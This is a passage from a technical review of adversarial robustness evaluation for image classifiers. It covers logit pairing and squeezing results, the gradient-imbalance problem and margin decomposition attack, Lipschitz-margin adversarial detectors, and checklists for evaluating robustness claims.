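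Running PGD for more steps was enough to overturn the ImageNet result. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

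Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore refutes the claim only for the public network. Outside researchers could never check the 27.9% figure because they did not have the networks that produced it.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Near some of them, the loss surface was bumpier than in an ordinary network, and the loss close to the image was lower. PGD needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded. They also point out that training used targeted attacks, which push an image towards one chosen class, so the network was never trained against the most damaging change overall.

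Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods on smaller datasets. They trained their own networks with clean pairing and squeezing, since Kannan and colleagues had released none. These are their MNIST results for 1,000 test images at a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The first column uses the standard PGD settings, and the others use steps about 20 times as large:

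| Training method | 40 steps, one start | 200 steps, one start | 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial, half the images attacked | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| The same with adversarial pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial, all images attacked | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
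| The same with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Stronger attacks removed almost all of the apparent robustness from clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the strongest attack reduced accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7% for squeezing and from 2.8% to zero for clean pairing. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that these two methods only make adversarial examples harder to find.

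When PGD was run 10,000 times on single images, only a few starting points for some images led to a final loss above 2.30, the level at which a ten-class prediction must be wrong. A researcher who tried one starting point would probably have counted such an image as robust.

Adversarial pairing did better. When it was added to adversarial training in which half the images in each batch were attacked, accuracy under the strongest attack rose by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When every training image was attacked, adding pairing changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Pairing may therefore only make up for the adversarial examples missing from the half-clean batches. Mosbach and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains are real, because pairing also distorts the loss surface and a stronger attack might remove them.

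Distillation makes logits much larger and squeezing makes them smaller, yet both defeated standard attacks without providing much real robustness. An evaluator therefore could not have used the size of the margins alone to decide which claims to trust. The attacks probably failed for different reasons. Rounding explains the failures on distilled networks. Against squeezing, large steps and many restarts helped, which suggests that standard attacks were getting stuck at local maxima. Rescaling the logits would not remove these maxima from the margin.

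### When half of the margin loss overwhelms the other

An attack can also fail on a smooth loss surface. The gradient of the margin loss has two terms, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the attack can fail when these terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

Their example has a single input value $x$ and two classes. The input starts at $x = 0$, where the classifier correctly predicts the first class, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and 2. Logits like these produce the pattern they describe:

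| | $x = -2$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Logit of the wrong class | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Logit margin | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that near $x = 0$, the true logit falls at a rate of 3 as $x$ increases and the wrong logit falls at a rate of 1. Increasing $x$ narrows the margin at a rate of 2, so an attack on the margin loss increases $x$. It ends at $x = 2$, where the margin is 1 and the prediction is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at $x = -2$.

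An attack designed only to raise the wrong logit would move left and succeed, even though the true logit rises at first in that direction. Rescaling the logits would not help the original attack, which would still move right.

The gradient in this example is accurate near the starting point, where moving right is the fastest way to narrow the margin, but following it leads to the wrong local maximum. "Imbalance" therefore describes one way an attack can end up at such a maximum. With a single input value, a few random starting points would probably solve the problem. An image has thousands of values, and Ma and colleagues report that random restarts do not easily solve the problem for images.

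The best evidence that this happens in real networks comes from a comparison that changed only the loss. It used 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, the full margin loss, and each half of the margin loss on its own. On a network with standard adversarial training, the full margin loss fooled the network on more images than either half did, as one would expect. On four other defended networks, raising the highest wrong logit alone worked better than the full margin loss.

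Ma and colleagues define a gradient imbalance ratio to measure the problem. They consider only the pixel values where the two terms point in opposite directions, and group them by which term is larger. They add up the absolute net gradients in each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. A ratio near 1 means neither term dominates.

Networks with high ratios often had overestimated robustness, but the ratio did not predict the size of the overestimate. MART had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, one of the four networks above, yet MART kept 51.5% accuracy under the new attack described below, while the other network kept 39.9%. The ratio describes the gradient at the original image and can change after a few attack steps.

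Ma and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the true class's probability towards 1, whereas label smoothing sets a lower target and shares the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.5, the usual targets are 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each wrong one. A network that matched these targets exactly would give the nine wrong classes equal logits and have a logit margin of $\log 11$, about 2.4, on every image.

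Adding label smoothing to an undefended CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but the new attack still reduced it to zero. With standard adversarial training, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15% but lowered it from 44.70% to 44.54% under the new attack. Label smoothing therefore made PGD less effective without making either network more robust. Imbalance may not be the only cause, because cross-entropy also averages over all nine wrong classes when their logits are equal.

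### The margin decomposition attack

The new attack splits the margin loss into its two terms. In a run of 100 steps, the first 20 use only one term, raising the highest wrong logit on some restarts and lowering the true logit on others. This gives the remaining 80 steps, which use the full margin loss, a deliberately chosen starting point. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and gradually shrinks to zero.

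Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. On six of them, margin decomposition lowered accuracy by more than two points below the best of four earlier untargeted attacks. These are the four with the largest drops, with standard adversarial training for comparison:

| Defence | PGD | Best earlier untargeted attack | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
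| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

All four defences beat standard adversarial training by at least 15 points under PGD but trail it by 8 to 10 points under AutoAttack. GAIRAT also lost its apparent advantage under stronger attack, but the diagnosis differs, because switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini-Wagner loss exposed GAIRAT and made almost no difference on these four networks. This comparison is less firm than Ma and colleagues' test of the separate halves, because their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack was weak on some other networks.

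The other two of the six are JARN-AT1 and, according to the results table, Ding and colleagues' MMA. The clean accuracies of MMA and another defence are switched between Ma and colleagues' tables, so their rows may have been swapped, which makes the attack's effect on MMA uncertain.

AutoAttack was stronger than margin decomposition on all four defences, by 3 to 9 points, largely because it attacks each wrong class in turn. When Ma and colleagues made their own attack do the same, it beat the best earlier targeted attack by at most 1.52 points, and on most networks the two were nearly equal. Trying every class seems to avoid most of the problem that splitting the loss was meant to fix.

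They also replaced two of AutoAttack's four parts with their own attacks. The new set lowered accuracy by at most 0.40 points more than the original did, and it was slightly weaker on two networks. Measured against these attacks, AutoAttack overestimated robustness only slightly.

### Detectors that flag small margins

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and reject inputs that look suspicious. Ngnawé and colleagues' detector flags images with small logit margins, so an attacker might evade it by pushing an image far past the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, argue that an attacker with a limited budget cannot push an image far enough.

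Let $q$ be the top-two margin, $x$ the original image and $x + \delta$ an adversarial example. If the network has an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of $L$, then

$$q(x + \delta) \leq \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 - q(x)$$

Before the attack, the original class's logit exceeds the new class's by at least $q(x)$. Afterwards, the new class's logit is higher by at least $q(x+\delta)$. The attack has therefore changed the difference between the two logits by at least $q(x) + q(x+\delta)$, and the Lipschitz constant limits that change to at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. With $L = 10$ and a perturbation of size 0.1, the limit is 1.41, so if the original margin was 1, the wrong class can lead by at most 0.41.

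A detector has only the image it receives, so it cannot compute $q(x)$. Because $q(x)$ is never negative, Zhang and colleagues instead reject every image whose margin is below $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$. If $L$ is a valid bound, this catches every successful attack within the $\ell_2$ budget, whatever method the attacker used.

The detector's drawback is that it also rejects clean images. It accepts an image only if the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ is at least $\epsilon$. The older Lipschitz guarantee of robustness has the same condition, so the detector rejects every image that the guarantee could not certify. On SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant, it rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

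Zhang and colleagues report that a detector based directly on SortNet's certified radii has a much higher false-alarm rate, for example 59.0% against 31.5% at a budget of 0.3. The difference cannot come from the new argument, because the two rules are the same inequality when they use the same constants. It may come from how each calculation converts SortNet's constant to the $\ell_2$ norm.

For ordinary networks, a valid global constant is too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local slope. The defender runs a short attack of its own, ten steps long, starting from the incoming image $z$ and staying within the budget. Let $g$ be the originally predicted class's margin at the end of that attack, which is negative if the prediction has changed. The estimated slope and the rule for rejecting an image are

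$$L' = \frac{q(z) - g}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}, \qquad q(z) + g \leq \sqrt{2}\,L'\,\epsilon$$

Substituting the first expression into the second gives $q(z) + g \leq q(z) - g$, which is true exactly when $g \leq 0$. The slope and the incoming image's margin cancel out. The detector rejects an image whenever the defender's own attack can change its prediction.

On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught every successful attack in the main test at budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. The original image is always within the budget of the adversarial example and has a different predicted class, so a change that flips the prediction back exists and the defender only has to find one. But the detector also rejected clean images whose prediction could be flipped in ten steps, which were about 30% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 93% at 0.5.

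A second detector first moves from the input to a nearby point where the margin is as large as possible, then compares the distance moved with the estimated slope. Its results on this network were almost the same. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this detector's false alarm rate at a budget of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, because fewer clean images were then close to a boundary.

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that takes 100 steps to make the wrong class's margin as large as possible within the budget. On CIFAR-10, none of these attacks evaded either detector. On ImageNet, up to 2.8% of attempts fooled the classifier and evaded the first detector, and up to 0.9% evaded the second.

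Those percentages are of all attempts, including the many that never fooled the classifier. At a budget of 0.1, the first detector missed 12.6% of the attacks that did fool the classifier. In each of these cases, the original image lay within the budget, but the defender's ten steps failed to reach it or any other point with a different prediction. Attackers usually have this problem, when their search misses a solution that exists.

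An attacker could look directly for misclassified images from which the defender's search stalls, for instance where the gradient is close to zero. A large wrong-class margin might stall the search, but making the margin large is a different objective. The adaptive test is therefore good evidence that the defence works against attackers who only want a confident wrong answer, but weaker evidence that it works against those who study the detector.

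The formal guarantee also became much weaker under the adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues count a detection as certified if the estimated slope is at least as large as the slope required by the line between the original and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, the certified share of successful attacks was 76% in the main test of the first detector and 9% under the adaptive attack. Taking the largest slope from several searches raised this share to 98%, but required more computation and caused a few more false alarms. In deployment, the defender does not have the original image and so cannot check whether a particular detection is certified.

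### Checks for claims about margins

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks that would have exposed earlier failures. Several apply to the cases above, though none is specifically about logit margins. The paper advises against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all.

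Their most important demand is for adaptive attacks. Evaluators should ask why existing attacks might fail on a defence, then change the attack accordingly. Even the best standard attack is not enough at its default settings, because its designers tuned it on older defences. If a defence changes the scale of the logits, evaluators should try the attack at several scales or use a loss that does not depend on scale. If the defence uses label smoothing, they should attack each wrong class separately.

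If an attack already uses enough steps, doubling them should not make it more successful. Checking this would have revealed the problem with adversarial logit pairing, which Engstrom and colleagues exposed just by raising the number of steps from 20 to 100, but not the problem with GAIRAT.

Evaluators should also start attacks from several random points. Carlini and colleagues say that at least ten have worked well in the past. That may be too few for a network trained with clean pairing. When Mosbach and colleagues tried 10,000 starting points on such a network, only a handful led to a successful attack on some images.

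An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that does not, on individual images as well as on average. When the reverse happens, gradient masking is likely. On the MNIST network trained with squeezing, the gradient-free attack SPSA left 54.1% accuracy, while default PGD, which uses gradients, left 70.6%. SPSA also did better on the adversarially trained network, but only by about two points. Such a gap is a warning sign, but its size does not show how much the attacks overestimate robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy of the squeezed network was at most 5%.

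Running both targeted and untargeted attacks is useful because one may succeed where the other fails. Many untargeted attacks work by lowering confidence in the true class, while targeted ones raise confidence in another class. This reasoning is close to Ma and colleagues' argument.

Another check is to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, which can reveal a failed attack that a single result at 8/255 would not. Accuracy should fall to zero once the budget is large enough, since a change of half the pixel range can turn any picture plain grey. If the margins are so large that the gradient rounds to zero, PGD stays at its starting point at every budget and the curve levels off before reaching zero.

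For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. A detector that rejected every image would catch every attack, and the margin-based detector on the standard CIFAR-10 network comes close to rejecting every image at a budget of 0.5.
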